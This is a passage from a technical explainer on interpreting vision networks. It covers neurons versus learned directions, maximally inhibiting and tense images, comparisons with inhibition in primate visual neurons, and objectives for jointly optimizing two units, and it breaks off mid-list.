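Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) ran the largest comparison with human participants, in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. They recruited 481 people for three online experiments, and 392 completed them successfully. Each participant saw nine photographs that strongly activated a unit and nine contrasting ones, then chose which of two new photographs belonged with the first nine, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The experiments covered 80 neurons in ResNet50 and 80 in VGG16, another ImageNet classifier, from many layers.

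Colin and colleagues paired each neuron with one learned direction:

1. Collect the 300 photographs that most strongly activate the neuron.
2. Factorize the whole layer's activations for these photographs into ten non-negative directions.
3. Keep the direction that is most often the strongest of the ten across the 300 photographs.

| Experiment | Network | Neurons | Learned directions | Reduction in errors |
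|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% | 22% |
| II, with matched categories | ResNet50 | 76.2% | 85.1% | 37% |
| III, with matched categories | VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% | 19% |

All three differences were statistically significant. The second experiment was meant to correct a flaw in the usual design. If a neuron responds to fish scales, the photographs that activate it most will show fish and those that activate it least may show dogs, so participants can choose the fish without noticing the scales. For experiments II and III, Colin and colleagues chose contrasting photographs from the same or related categories. The gap between neurons and learned directions in ResNet50 then grew from 4.7 to 8.9 percentage points. They say the correction only partly worked.

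People's accuracy with learned directions rose with depth in both networks (correlations of 0.35 and 0.38), whereas the correlations for neurons were weaker and not significant after correction for multiple tests. So learned directions are most useful in later layers. But people did far better than chance with neurons too, so the results don't justify treating single neurons as meaningless.

The choice of basis also changed which network appeared clearer. With learned directions, people did better on ResNet50 than on VGG16, but with neurons there was no significant difference. Colin and colleagues attribute this to greater superposition in ResNet50. As evidence, they measured how closely each learned direction d aligns with a single axis:

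(√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1)

Here p is the number of channels, ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and ‖d‖₂ is the length of d. The score is 1 for a single channel and 0 for equal weights on all channels. The learned directions averaged 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16. In a layer with 256 channels, equal weights on 100 of them would score 0.40, and equal weights on 86 about 0.45. By this measure, the directions in both networks are far from single neurons, and the difference between the networks is small. Superposition and a rotated set of features that don't overlap can also get the same score.

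All of these comparisons relied mainly on photographs. They show that some learned directions have a more consistent meaning than neurons. This makes those directions promising targets, but the comparisons didn't measure whether optimized images of them are easier to understand.

Recent work often starts from learned directions. Bozoukov reports examples of superposition across layers in InceptionV1, which would mean that even a direction within one layer can be too narrow a target. In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to several vision transformers. They showed people a feature visualization and maps of the important image regions, then asked them to predict where the feature would activate in a new image. Features from models trained without labels, and from large general-purpose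 models, were consistently harder to predict than those from models trained with labels, so progress on finding directions in one network may not carry over to others. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) adds a test of whether people can accurately describe a feature.

Another approach is to keep the neuron but separate its inputs. *PURE* (Dreyer, 2024) splits a neuron with several meanings into purer features by identifying the different circuits, or parts of the network, that activate it. In an evaluation of the resulting feature visualizations with CLIP, this method did better than one based on neuron activations.

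### Interpretable to people or used by the network

Testing whether people can interpret a direction is separate from testing whether the network uses it, because a direction can be clear to people without playing any part in the network's decisions. For example, the clusters in Klindt and colleagues' untrained network appeared before it had learned to classify anything. Conversely, Bau and colleagues' rotation reduced the number of recognizable concepts by 80% without changing the network's decisions.

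Colin and colleagues did test whether the network uses each unit. They took the 300 photographs that most strongly activated the unit and estimated its contribution to the class by multiplying its activation by the logit gradient, as Carter and colleagues did to label the Activation Atlas. Neurons and learned directions had similar importance in ResNet50, and the learned directions were slightly more important in VGG16. It is therefore unlikely that the learned directions people preferred were clear but irrelevant to the network's output. However, a gradient describes only small changes, so deleting or altering a direction and measuring the effect would be a stronger test.

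The network's computation doesn't clearly favour either kind of target, since the ReLU acts on single neurons but the next layer takes weighted sums of them, which correspond to directions. An activation's direction also doesn't fully determine what later layers compute. The *Polytope Lens* paper describes features as directions, with an activation's direction giving its meaning and its length giving its strength. The faint car in the example above has the same direction as the ordinary car, but the car unit doesn't respond to it because the sum of the two channels doesn't exceed the threshold.

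Learned directions also depend on the researcher's choices. In Gorton's experiment, the strength of the double-curve latent changed with a single training setting. Her decision to train on separate branches mattered too. When she later trained an autoencoder on all of mixed3b, even the feature most concentrated in the 5×5 branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there. Gorton says that the features she found remain valid, but that an autoencoder trained on one branch will miss others. Colin and colleagues chose non-negative factorization partly because sparse autoencoders are sensitive to their settings, but they still had to choose how many photographs and directions to use. They also learned a separate set of directions for each neuron, so their results may not hold for one dictionary trained on a whole layer.

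Before relying on an image of a learned direction, it is therefore worth training a second dictionary with different settings to see whether a similar direction appears. Neurons don't need this check because they are the same for everyone who uses the same trained network, even if a neuron such as unit 359 of mixed3b may respond to two different curves.

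## Minimizing a unit: what its negative side shows

Feature visualization normally searches for an image that maximizes a unit's value, but the same program can also search for one that minimizes it, called a *maximally inhibiting image*. This image might show what counts as evidence against the unit's feature, depending on what later layers do with negative values. In most convolutional layers, a ReLU removes them.

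### The objective and the final ReLU

The objective is −pre[x, y, z] for a spatial neuron and −mean pre[·, ·, z] for a channel. Its gradient is the ordinary gradient with the sign reversed, so any activation maximization program can minimize a unit. *Learned Features*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's *Interpretable Machine Learning*, describes this as maximizing the negative direction.

Minimization has to target the unit's value before the ReLU. After the ReLU, the lowest possible value is zero, and every image that leaves the unit inactive reaches it. If the starting noise gives the unit a pre-ReLU value of 0.5, minimizing the post-ReLU value soon brings it to zero, where the gradient vanishes while the image still looks like noise. A zero gradient would stop every minimization this way, whereas it stops maximization only if the unit starts out inactive. Vogt recommends using the pre-activation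 for this reason in seminar slides on feature visualization.

*Feature Visualization* notes that optimization generally gives one extremely positive example and, with some creativity, a very negative one. One of its figures shows examples from the range between them, including photographs with minimal and slightly negative activation. Readers can use these photographs to check whether the negative image resembles anything that lowers the unit's activation in practice.

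### Opposite filters and unrelated objects

If orange on the left and blue on the right excites a first-layer filter most, the reverse inhibits it most, as with any linear unit. Networks often have a separate filter for the reversed pattern. The first layer of InceptionV1, like that of other vision models, contains many *Gabor filters*, which respond to edges in a particular orientation and almost always come in pairs with opposite weights, w and −w. Without biases, the two units compute ReLU(w · x) and ReLU(−w · x). An edge with w · x = 3 produces outputs of 3 and 0, and the same edge with light and dark swapped produces 0 and 3. Some units in the next layer add the two outputs, so they respond to the edge whichever side is dark. The ReLU removes the negative half of each filter's response, but the partner filter supplies it, so the negative image of one unit is the positive image of the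 other and shows a pattern the network uses.

Curve detectors have opposites too, since a curve that bends the other way inhibits them. This is probably because the two curves have similar edges at their midpoints, where they run in the same direction, so the detector needs negative weights to tell them apart.

In deeper layers, the images that maximize and minimize a unit can look unrelated. *Learned Features* gives the example of channel 484 in mixed4d, before the ReLU. Wheels activate it most, while the image that drives it negative shows something that seems to have eyes. Molnar makes the stronger claim that positive and negative activations are unrelated. According to a copy of the chapter, the code for both images is in a Lucid notebook called "negative_neurons".

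The ReLUs in earlier layers help explain this. Pixels can move in either direction from their average, so reversing an image reverses the response of a first-layer filter. A deeper unit takes its input from activations that are never below zero:

pre = b + Σ_k w_k · a_k, with every a_k ≥ 0

Suppose b is 0, a channel for wheels has a weight of 2, and a channel for eyes has a weight of −1. Removing every wheel from the image only brings the unit down to 0, and going lower requires adding eyes. The most inhibiting image therefore shows whatever excites the channels with negative weights, which needn't look like the opposite of a wheel. These weights are invented, but anyone could check the real ones for unit 484.

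For some units, the negative image may be more informative than the positive one. One channel in mixed3a detects black-and-white images. Almost all of its large weights are negative and come from channels that respond to colors. Its value is therefore high when no color is present, as in countless gray images. Minimizing it should show which colors suppress it.

Studying both ends of every unit takes a lot more work. InceptionV1 has over 5,000 channels, and *Learned Features* calculates that showing both ends of each, with four photographs per end, would take more than 50,000 images. The chapter also notes that Bau and colleagues' method for matching channels to labelled concepts uses only high activations, and suggests looking at the lowest ones too.

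### What training leaves undetermined

In their 2024 paper on inhibition, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues doubt that a unit's negative extreme has to mean anything. They argue that the ReLU also blocks the gradient of the training loss whenever the unit's value is negative.

Suppose a wheel detector has a value of 0.8 for a photograph of a face, and this makes the classification worse. Training lowers the value until it falls below zero. After that, the photograph no longer affects the detector's weights through that position. The next layer receives zero whether the value is −0.1 or −40, so training doesn't favor putting one image further below zero than another.

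The negative image still reflects training, which shaped the weights that produce a value of −40. Those weights also keep the detector off for ordinary photographs of faces. But an optimized image can combine many inhibiting patterns that never occur together, and nothing in training pushed that combination toward a coherent meaning.

Hamblin, Saha and colleagues tested whether people can make sense of inhibiting images. Their experiment had 48 participants and used 15 directions, which they had found by clustering, from each of three InceptionV1 layers. In each trial, participants chose from nine candidate images. They were good at picking out the new exciting image in all three layers, but they were significantly better at picking out the inhibiting image in the earliest layer than in the other two.

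This is what we would expect if early features have natural opposites, such as reversed edges, and later ones don't. But inhibiting images in later layers could still be meaningful. If a direction has negative weights for eyes, lettering and grass, each inhibiting image may have a clear cause, even though seeing eyes and lettering wouldn't help anyone predict grass. The experiment tested clustered directions, so the results for single channels could be different.

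The same problem affects other experiments that contrast minimally activating images with strongly activating ones. If the minimally activating images have nothing in common, participants have to rely on the strongly activating images alone.

### Where negative values still matter

The objection applies to values that a ReLU cuts off. In a layer without an activation function, the next layer receives −5 and −1 as different numbers. A leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.1 passes them on as −0.5 and −0.1, so the difference can still affect training.

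Even an ordinary ReLU transmits inhibition if the unit normally has a positive value. If a large bias gives a unit a value of 5 for a blank image, the next layer can detect a pattern that lowers it to 1. The ReLU removes only the part below zero. It is therefore worth checking how often a unit's pre-ReLU value is positive on a set of photographs before interpreting its negative image.

The negative of a direction v is another direction, and the next layer may use both. In the earlier example of a layer with two channels, the next layer detects cats with the weights (1, −1) and foxes with (−1, 1), so minimizing the cat direction gives a fox. But if all the weights in v are positive and the activations come after a ReLU, h · (−v) can't be higher than zero, and all images that leave those channels inactive minimize v equally well.

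Class logits have no ReLU after them either. Training lowers the logit of a wrong class j in proportion to its probability p_j, so the effect weakens as the logit falls but never quite stops. With two classes and a logit of 5 for the correct one, p_j is about 0.0067 when the wrong class has a logit of 0, and about 0.000045, or 150 times smaller, when it has a logit of −5. Training therefore has little influence on which images get the very lowest logits.

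Minimizing a class score also doesn't specify what the image should show instead. The "ladybug" logit may be low only because all the logits are low. Minimizing log p_k avoids this problem, but any image that clearly belongs to one of the other 999 classes would also have a low log p_k.

### Brain cells with a high resting rate

A neuron in the brain can't fire less than zero times per second, so a normally silent one has the same limitation as a unit after a ReLU. But a neuron that fires steadily at rest can slow down, which makes inhibition visible. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (Karantzas, Franke and colleagues, 2026) used such neurons to study what inhibits cells in V1, the primary visual cortex, and V4, a later visual area.

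They recorded 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4 while macaque monkeys looked at thousands of photographs. They then trained a "digital twin", a neural network that predicts each neuron's response to an image, and kept the 443 V1 neurons and 205 V4 neurons that it predicted well. They used the twin in two ways:

1. Starting from noise, they optimized one image to maximize the predicted response and another to minimize it.
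2. They ranked 1.2 million photographs by predicted response and looked at both ends of the ranking.

They gave all the images the same overall contrast within the neuron's receptive field. Otherwise, a faint image might have produced a weak response just because it was faint.

Neurons with higher resting rates tended to respond to a wider range of photographs, some with activity above the resting rate and others with activity below it. Karantzas and colleagues call these neurons "non-sparse". "Sparse" neurons respond strongly to a few images and stay close to their resting rate for the rest. Neurons vary continuously between these two types, so the division into groups is for convenience.

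Among the non-sparse neurons, the least exciting images were as coherent as the most exciting ones. In V1, the least exciting images contained edges and textures that differed from the preferred pattern in orientation, scale or other respects. In V4, both the least and the most exciting images showed distinct combinations of contours, textures and colors. Karantzas and colleagues measured this coherence with DreamSim, a model of how similar images look to people. For each neuron, they compared the ten least activating photographs with each other and with random photographs. The least activating photographs resembled each other more than they resembled random ones, and the difference was about the same for the most activating photographs.

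They also simulated the two classic types of V1 cell as a control. A simulated simple cell computes a dot product with a Gabor filter. The photographs that activated it least had its preferred orientation but with the light and dark bands shifted, much like those for a first-layer filter in a network. A simulated complex cell squares and combines several such responses, and the photographs that activated it least showed no coherent pattern. Neither model explains the variety of images that inhibit the real neurons.

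The best evidence comes from the recordings. For each neuron, Karantzas and colleagues took the test photograph with the lowest predicted response and checked the recorded response. For non-sparse neurons, it was below the resting rate. For sparse neurons, it could fall almost anywhere in the neuron's range, although the twin correctly identified photographs that excited them. This is the biological counterpart of the ReLU objection, because the low end of a sparse neuron's range contains too little information for a model to learn to rank the images there.

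A V4 neuron's most and least activating images also helped explain its responses to ordinary images. Karantzas and colleagues placed about 200,000 images on a plane according to their similarity to each of the two. A linear fit explained on average 23% of the variance in predicted responses for non-sparse neurons and 13% for sparse ones. Replacing the least activating image with a random one worsened the fit for non-sparse neurons but made little difference for sparse ones. Images that strongly excited one neuron also often inhibited others, including neurons in a different monkey. This resembles the paired filters in InceptionV1, although the brain's pairs are much less exact. Karantzas and colleagues also draw a parallel with DINO, a vision model trained without labels, in which some directions across many units have opposite meanings at their two ends.

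Most of these results depend on the twin's predictions. Separately trained models also predicted that the optimized images would be among the least exciting, but Karantzas and colleagues didn't show those images to the animals. A reviewer wrote, in a comment eLife published with *Dual-feature selectivity*, that it remains unclear what the inhibitory axes are and how they arise.

Other recent work also finds structure at the low end. *A tale of two tails* (Gondur, Stan and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons in the primate visual cortex have "two-tailed" responses to natural images, with anti-preferred images at one end and preferred images at the other. *Letting the neural code speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether words can describe what inhibits a neuron. For each neuron, a language model wrote a description based on captions of the 15 least activating photographs,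 and an image generator made new pictures from it. For 97.6% of V4 neurons, these pictures brought the predicted response below the 5th percentile of the neuron's responses to natural images. The figure for V1 was only 56%, perhaps because the simple visual patterns V1 neurons respond to are hard to put into words. The test used a digital twin instead of new recordings, and some of the researchers also worked on the study by Karantzas and colleagues, so it isn't fully independent confirmation.

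### Images that excite and inhibit at once

Many units in a convolutional network are closer to the sparse neurons, because they are inactive for most images. Negative weights can matter for such a unit, but only when something else in the image would otherwise activate it. The next table shows this for a unit with a bias of zero. The positive and negative sums are the total contributions of the unit's positive and negative weights.

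| Image | Positive sum | Negative sum | Before the ReLU | Output | Output without the negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exciting | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Maximally inhibiting | 0 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Tense | 10 | −10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The maximally inhibiting image gives the unit its lowest value before the ReLU, but the negative weights don't change the unit's output for that image. They change the output only for the tense image, lowering it from 10 to 0. Minimizing the unit would never find the tense image, because the unit's value before the ReLU is no lower for it than for a blank image.

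Hamblin, Saha and colleagues therefore propose studying *maximally tense images*, which strongly excite and inhibit a unit at the same time. The method works as follows:

1. Run a photograph through the network and work out how much each activation in the preceding layer contributes to the unit. For a unit that takes a weighted sum of these activations, the contribution is w_k · a_k.
2. Add up the positive and the negative contributions separately.
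3. Repeat this for many photographs, and select those for which both sums are large.
4. For each selected photograph, make one image of what excites the unit and another of what inhibits it.

The images in the last step are called *attribution inversions*. Each one targets a pattern of contributions, so an objective that rewards alignment as well as size, such as the cosine-weighted dot product, suits them well. For unit 484 of mixed4d, a photograph of a dog in front of a car might be tense, in which case we would expect wheels in the exciting part and eyes in the inhibiting part.

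A simpler approach is to find the channels with large negative weights to the unit and look at the images that excite them. This shows what could inhibit the unit, but not whether those features ever appear together with something that excites it. If wheels excited a unit and eyes inhibited it, but the two never occurred in the same photograph, the negative weight for eyes would rarely change the output.

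### When a network needs inhibition

Hamblin, Saha and colleagues use the exclusive-or function (XOR) to show that inhibition can be necessary. XOR is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A small ReLU network can compute it with two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), output = ReLU(h₁ − 2h₂)

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Positive sum | Negative sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
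| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

A ReLU network needs negative weights to compute XOR. If all the weights are positive or zero, raising an input can never lower the output, whatever the biases are. But the XOR output has to fall from 1 to 0 when the first input is 1 and the second rises from 0 to 1.

The input (1, 1) is the only tense one, and the negative weight exists to handle it. Minimizing the output unit would not single it out, because (0, 0) and (1, 1) both give 0 before the final ReLU, the lowest value among the four inputs. If the optimizer can go beyond these inputs, it will find a lower value at (2, 2), which gives 4 − 2 · 3 = −2, and then move to still larger inputs that the function was never meant to handle.

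One problem with tense images is that superposition can produce them too. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues demonstrate this with toy models, and the cat, fox and car example shows how it happens. For a car, the cat unit, ReLU(h₁ − h₂), receives contributions of 1 and −1. The car is therefore a tense image for the cat unit, although it looks nothing like a cat.

The network needs the negative weight in both cases, but for different reasons. In the XOR network, the weight stops the unit from responding to a combination of things that would each excite it separately. In the cat unit, it only cancels the interference caused by cats and cars sharing a channel.

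Learned directions could help tell the cases apart. If a sparse autoencoder finds a direction (1, 1) for cars, its total contribution to the cat unit is 1 − 1 = 0, so the car no longer counts as tense. But the tension could also disappear in the XOR network. If the autoencoder assigns a single direction, (2, 1), to the case where both inputs are present, that direction contributes 2 − 2 · 1 = 0. Changing the inputs is a better test. Removing either input from (1, 1) activates the XOR unit, whereas removing parts of the car should never activate the cat unit.

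## Optimizing two neurons together

To study how two units interact, a researcher can optimize one image for both. The usual objective is the sum of the two channel objectives. Lucent's documentation gives such a sum as an example, and the library also lets users subtract, multiply and divide objectives. The way the objectives are combined matters a lot, because an image can produce a high total without exciting both units.

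### What a sum rewards

If two channels belong to the same layer, the sum of their mean activations, a₁ + a₂, is the dot product of the layer's average activation vector with a vector that has a 1 for each of the two channels and a 0 for all the others. The sum is therefore a direction objective, and giving the channels unequal weights only changes the direction. Lucent has a direction objective that takes one weight for every channel in a layer.

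Channels in different layers don't share an activation space. You could join the axes of both layers into one larger space, as Shinkle and Lescroart did with 21 layers, but the two channels may still differ in grid size, receptive field and typical activation. The earlier channel can also affect the later one. Suppose the earlier channel has the value a before its ReLU and the later one has the value c − 2·ReLU(a), where c comes from other channels and stays fixed. The sum of the two values is c − a when a is positive and c + a when a is negative, so it is largest at a = 0. Maximizing the sum therefore switches the earlier channel off, even though the objective includes it with a positive sign.

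An image can also score highly on the sum without any interaction between the units. One channel may dominate because its activations are larger. For example, two linear units might have perpendicular weight vectors, w₁ with length 3 and w₂ with length 1. Among images with a norm of 1, the one that maximizes the sum lies along w₁ + w₂. It activates the first unit at 2.85, or 95% of its maximum, and the second at 0.32, or 32%. The image looks mostly like the first pattern only because the first unit has larger weights.

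The two patterns may also appear in different parts of the image. A channel's mean rises no matter where its pattern appears, so an image with one pattern on the left and the other on the right can raise both means, even if no spatial neuron has both patterns in its receptive field.

The pattern that is easier to produce may also take over the whole image. Suppose the first pattern fills a share s of the image, the second fills the rest, and each channel's mean is proportional to its pattern's share. If the channels' means are A and B when their own patterns fill the image, the sum is sA + (1 − s)B. With A = 105 and B = 100, the sum is highest at s = 1, so a 5% lead is enough to remove the second pattern. In practice, crowded copies interfere, so the last copies of a pattern may add less than the first, and a divided image can give a higher sum.

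*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) reports this problem with class units. In its example of optimizing for "bell pepper" and "candle" together, the final image shows a bell pepper and no candles if the "bell pepper" unit is easier to activate.

### Weights, shared positions, products and minimums

Dividing each channel by the highest value it reaches on its own removes the difference in scale. The next table compares four possible images for two channels whose individual maxima are 10 and 5, so the scaled columns use a₁/10 and a₂/5.

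| Image | a₁ and a₂ | Sum | Scaled sum | Product | Minimum | Scaled minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pattern only | 10 and 0 | 10 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second pattern only | 0 and 5 | 5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixture A | 7 and 2 | 9 | 1.1 | 14 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Mixture B | 3 and 3 | 6 | 0.9 | 9 | 3 | 0.3 |

The plain sum is highest for the first pattern alone, while the scaled sum is highest for mixture A. The plain minimum is highest for mixture B because an activation of 3 counts the same in both channels, although it is 30% of the first channel's maximum and 60% of the second's. The product doesn't need scaling, because dividing one channel by a constant divides every product by the same constant and leaves their order unchanged.

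Weights can't always produce a mixture. Suppose the best available mixture has activations of 4 and 2, or 0.4 and 0.4 after scaling. With a weight of w on the first channel and 1 − w on the second, it scores 0.4. The better of the two single-pattern images scores at least 0.5 for any w, so no choice of weights makes the mixture the best image. Maximizing either the product or the minimum of the two activations does make it the best image.

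Targeting two spatial neurons at the same position keeps their patterns from appearing in separate parts of the image, but only if the receptive fields are small. From mixed4b onwards, one receptive field can cover the whole image, which leaves room for two patterns side by side. Another way to favor patterns that appear together is to multiply the two channels' activations at each position and maximize the mean of these products. If two positions have the activations (4, 0) and (0, 4), this mean is 0, but the product of the channel means is 2 × 2 = 4. If both positions have (2, 2), both results are 4. Multiplying two of Lucent's channel objectives gives the product of the means, so it doesn't require the patterns to share a position.

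The product balances its two terms because its gradient is a₂∇a₁ + a₁∇a₂. For mixture A, this gives the weaker channel's gradient a weight of 7 and the stronger channel's a weight of 2. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) uses the same principle to make partly transparent images. Optimization normally makes such an image fully opaque, because that gives the network its best input. The article therefore multiplies the original objective by one minus the image's mean opacity, so the optimizer mostly reduces opacity when the image is nearly opaque and mostly raises the original objective when it is very transparent.

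Maximizing the product of two activations is risky when they can be negative. At (−1, −1) the product is 1, and the gradient pushes both activations further down. One solution is to maximize the sum until both activations are positive, then switch to the product.

The minimum puts all the weight on the weaker channel until it catches up. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs* comes close to this by subtracting a penalty for the gap between the two activations:

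a₁ + a₂ − γ|a₁ − a₂| = (1 + γ) · min(a₁, a₂) + (1 − γ) · max(a₁, a₂)

With γ = 1, the score is twice the weaker activation. With γ above 1, the stronger activation has a negative weight, so the optimizer can improve the score by weakening that activation.

An ordinary minimum switches abruptly from one channel to the other. A smooth version is −(1/α) · log(exp(−αa₁) + exp(−αa₂)), where α controls the sharpness. For activations of 7 and 2, it puts 99% of the weight on the weaker channel if α is 1, and 62% if α is 0.1. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) uses a smooth minimum to create images that neural networks classify differently. Its experiment on small color photographs starts with a sharpness of 1. With the same setting, the smooth minimum would behave almost like an ordinary one for channels with activations in the hundreds.

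Maximizing the difference between two channels' activations, a₁ − a₂, gives an image that excites the first channel without exciting the second. If the activations are taken before the ReLU, the difference keeps rising as a₂ falls below zero, even though the next layer receives zero from that channel. Taking a₂ after the ReLU avoids this, because suppressing the second channel further doesn't increase the difference once the channel is inactive.

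*NeuroVolve* (Chen, Jamison and colleagues, 2025) makes images for pairs of regions in the human brain by maximizing the plain sum or difference of their average responses, as predicted by a model. In one example, maximizing a sum raised the predicted responses of both V1 and a face-selective area. In another, maximizing a difference raised the predicted response of a scene-selective area and lowered that of the face-selective area. A second predictive model, not used in the optimization, showed similar changes, which makes it less likely that the images merely exploit errors in the first model. However, the brain scans of new participants tested images made for the amygdala, not for these pairs.

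### A joint score from Lucid

Lucid's example code optimizes one image for mixed4b:111, labeled "large fluffy", and mixed4a:476, labeled "art". In one set of runs, each with 512 steps, the scores were:

| Objective | Score |
|---|---|
| mixed4b:111 alone | 791 |
| mixed4a:476 alone | 1,147 |
| Both together | 1,273 |

If one image could excite both channels as strongly as their separate images do, it would score 791 + 1,147 = 1,938. The joint image reached 66% of that, which is weak evidence of compatibility because an image with only the "art" pattern would reach 59% even if the other channel stayed at zero. If each channel's score were proportional to the area its pattern covered, splitting the image between the two patterns would score no more than that. The joint image scored 126 points above the "art" channel's separate score of 1,147, which is 16% of the distance from 1,147 to 1,938.

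The total also doesn't show how much each channel contributed. If neither channel exceeded its own score in the table, mixed4b:111 contributed between 126 and 791, and mixed4a:476 contributed between 482 and 1,147. The image could therefore excite one channel fully and the other weakly, or be a balanced mixture of the two.

Even these limits are unreliable. Two other 512-step runs for mixed4a:476 alone, with a later version of Lucid, reached 1,281 and 1,235, the first of which is higher than the joint score. Part of the increase over 1,147 may come from the change of version, but the runs show that 1,147 isn't the channel's maximum. If the maximum is at least 1,281, the "large fluffy" channel may have contributed nothing to the joint score. The score at any single step also fluctuates, because the program shifts, scales and rotates the image at random.

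A single run of 512 steps finds an image with the recorded score, but a better image may exist. To measure compatibility, you would need to repeat all three optimizations from several random starts, continue until the scores level off, and record both channels' values for the joint image.

### What joint images can look like

In the best-known example, from *Feature Visualization*, adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron produces a black-and-white version of the mosaic. The article compares this to arithmetic with word embeddings.

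Optimizing two neurons together adds their objectives, not their images. The optimizer finds a new image that activates both neurons, whereas averaging a colored mosaic with a black-and-white picture would give a pale mosaic with the other picture showing through. This pair may be especially easy to combine, because one neuron is sensitive to color and the other mostly to shapes. If mainly color inhibits the first neuron, as with the black-and-white channel in mixed3a, that neuron puts little constraint on the shapes in the image. When two neurons respond to different shapes, the image has to divide its space between their patterns or merge them.

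*Synthesizing the preferred inputs* combines the class "brambling", a small finch, with about 30 other classes, and does the same for "candle". The penalty keeps the two activations similar. Some pairs merge into one plausible object. For example, "goldfish" and "brambling" produce a red brambling, with the goldfish's color and the brambling's shape. Other pairs produce something unrealistic, such as a brambling with a gazelle's horns. Still others produce one scene with both objects, such as a brambling on a dining table.

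The remaining cases are less obvious. Optimizing "American lobster" and "candle" together produces images of people eating lobster from a plate rather than a burning lobster. "Prison" and "candle" produce images of a prison at night. In the paper's interpretation, the second target helped to uncover different facets of a single class.

These images come from a generator trained to produce realistic pictures, and the optimizer adjusts the generator's input instead of the pixels. Some of the coherence may therefore come from the generator. It may be much better at producing a lobster on a plate than a lobster on fire, even if both would activate the two class units. Repeating the optimization without a generator would help separate the classifier's effect on the images from the generator's.

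### Interpolating between two channels

Instead of optimizing one joint image, you can make a row of images that gradually shifts the weight from one channel to the other:

objective for image i = (1 − tᵢ) · a₁ + tᵢ · a₂

With five images, t takes the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so the weights run from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The first and last images are the ordinary channel visualizations. If both channels are in the same layer, each image targets a different direction, but the evenly spaced weights give unevenly spaced directions, at angles of 0°, 18°, 45°, 72° and 90°. Lucent includes this interpolation as a built-in objective.

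Lucid's example uses mixed4a:476 and mixed4a:460. Optimized separately, these channels reached 1,281 and 1,673, so the second has more influence at equal weights. If the image could show only one pattern at a time, the second would become the better choice at t = 0.43, before the middle of the row. Dividing each channel by its own maximum would move that point to 0.5.

After 512 steps, the five images had a total score of 5,701. If each image had shown only the pattern with the higher weighted score, with the other channel at zero, the total would have been about 6,005. The score therefore isn't evidence that the middle images excite both channels. The pictures give some evidence of interaction, since the "art" pattern begins to include round ovals in the second image. Showing both channels' activations under each image would make it easier to check whether both are excited.

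The images are hard to compare because every run starts from different noise. An eye may appear at the top left of one image and near the bottom of the next, even if both have the same objective. These changes in layout can hide the smaller changes caused by the weights.

A shared component solves most of this problem. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* builds image i as

image i = σ(uniqueᵢ + shared)

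where σ is the logistic function, which keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. Every image has its own full-resolution component, and all the images use the same component at a lower resolution. Lucid's example combines several shared components, with widths between 8 and 64 pixels for images 128 pixels wide. Some are the same for the entire row. Others change gradually from the first image to the last.

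The article explains the effect with two numbers, x and y, that each minimize (z² − 1)². Each can end at 1 or at −1. If they start at random and move independently, they end on opposite sides half the time. Now write x = u + s and y = v + s, where s is shared, and start from x = 0.3 and y = −0.1 like this:

1. On its own, x would move up at a rate of 1.09 and y would move down at a rate of 0.40.
2. The shared number s receives both gradients, so it moves up at a rate of 0.69.
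3. Adding this to each number's own movement, x rises at a rate of about 1.79 and y rises at about 0.30.
4. The number y soon becomes positive, and both end at 1.

Similarly, if most images in the row have a slight tendency to develop an eye at the top left, the shared component can push the others toward doing the same. The shared component makes aligned solutions easier to reach without changing the objective. It doesn't rule out any set of images, because each image still has its own full-resolution component.

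*Feature Visualization* also uses a small alignment term that rewards similar activations in earlier layers. Lucent's version penalizes the distance between images' activations at a chosen layer, with a smaller penalty for images further apart in the row. This makes the row smoother, but each image's objective then depends on its neighbours as well as the two channels. Lucent's documentation suggests that the term may be obsolete, since a shared component works quite well by itself.

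A smooth row of images is therefore weak evidence that the two features form a continuum in the network, especially if the program used an alignment term. Without that term, an abrupt switch between patterns would suggest that the features compete, though starting noise could also cause the switch in a single run. *Feature Visualization* also cautions that interpolation shows how a few directions interact, while a real image involves hundreds.

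### Correlation and compatibility

Two neurons may rarely fire together because the network can't activate both at once, or because photographs rarely contain both of their features. A simple model shows why responses to photographs may not distinguish these cases. Let g₁ and g₂ be the amounts of two stripe patterns in an image, and let two neurons compute

pre₁ = g₁ − k·g₂ and pre₂ = g₂ − k·g₁

where k measures how strongly each pattern inhibits the other neuron.

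| Inhibition k | First pattern only | Second pattern only | Both patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 and −0.5 | −0.5 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 and −1 | −1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| 1.5 | 1 and −1.5 | −1.5 and 1 | −0.5 and −0.5 |

If each photograph contains only one pattern, the neurons have a correlation of −1 for all three values of k, but they can fire together only when k is below 1. Testing whether they can fire together requires showing the network an image with both patterns, which optimization can create.

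Hamblin and colleagues did this with pairs of InceptionV1 neurons in their 2024 paper on feature combinations. They point out that people have no difficulty recognizing a "broccoli elephant", although no photograph shows one, and ask which combinations a classifier can represent. For each pair, they did the following:

1. Record the layer's responses to a sample of ImageNet photographs, and select pairs with the highest correlation, the lowest correlation, or a correlation close to zero.
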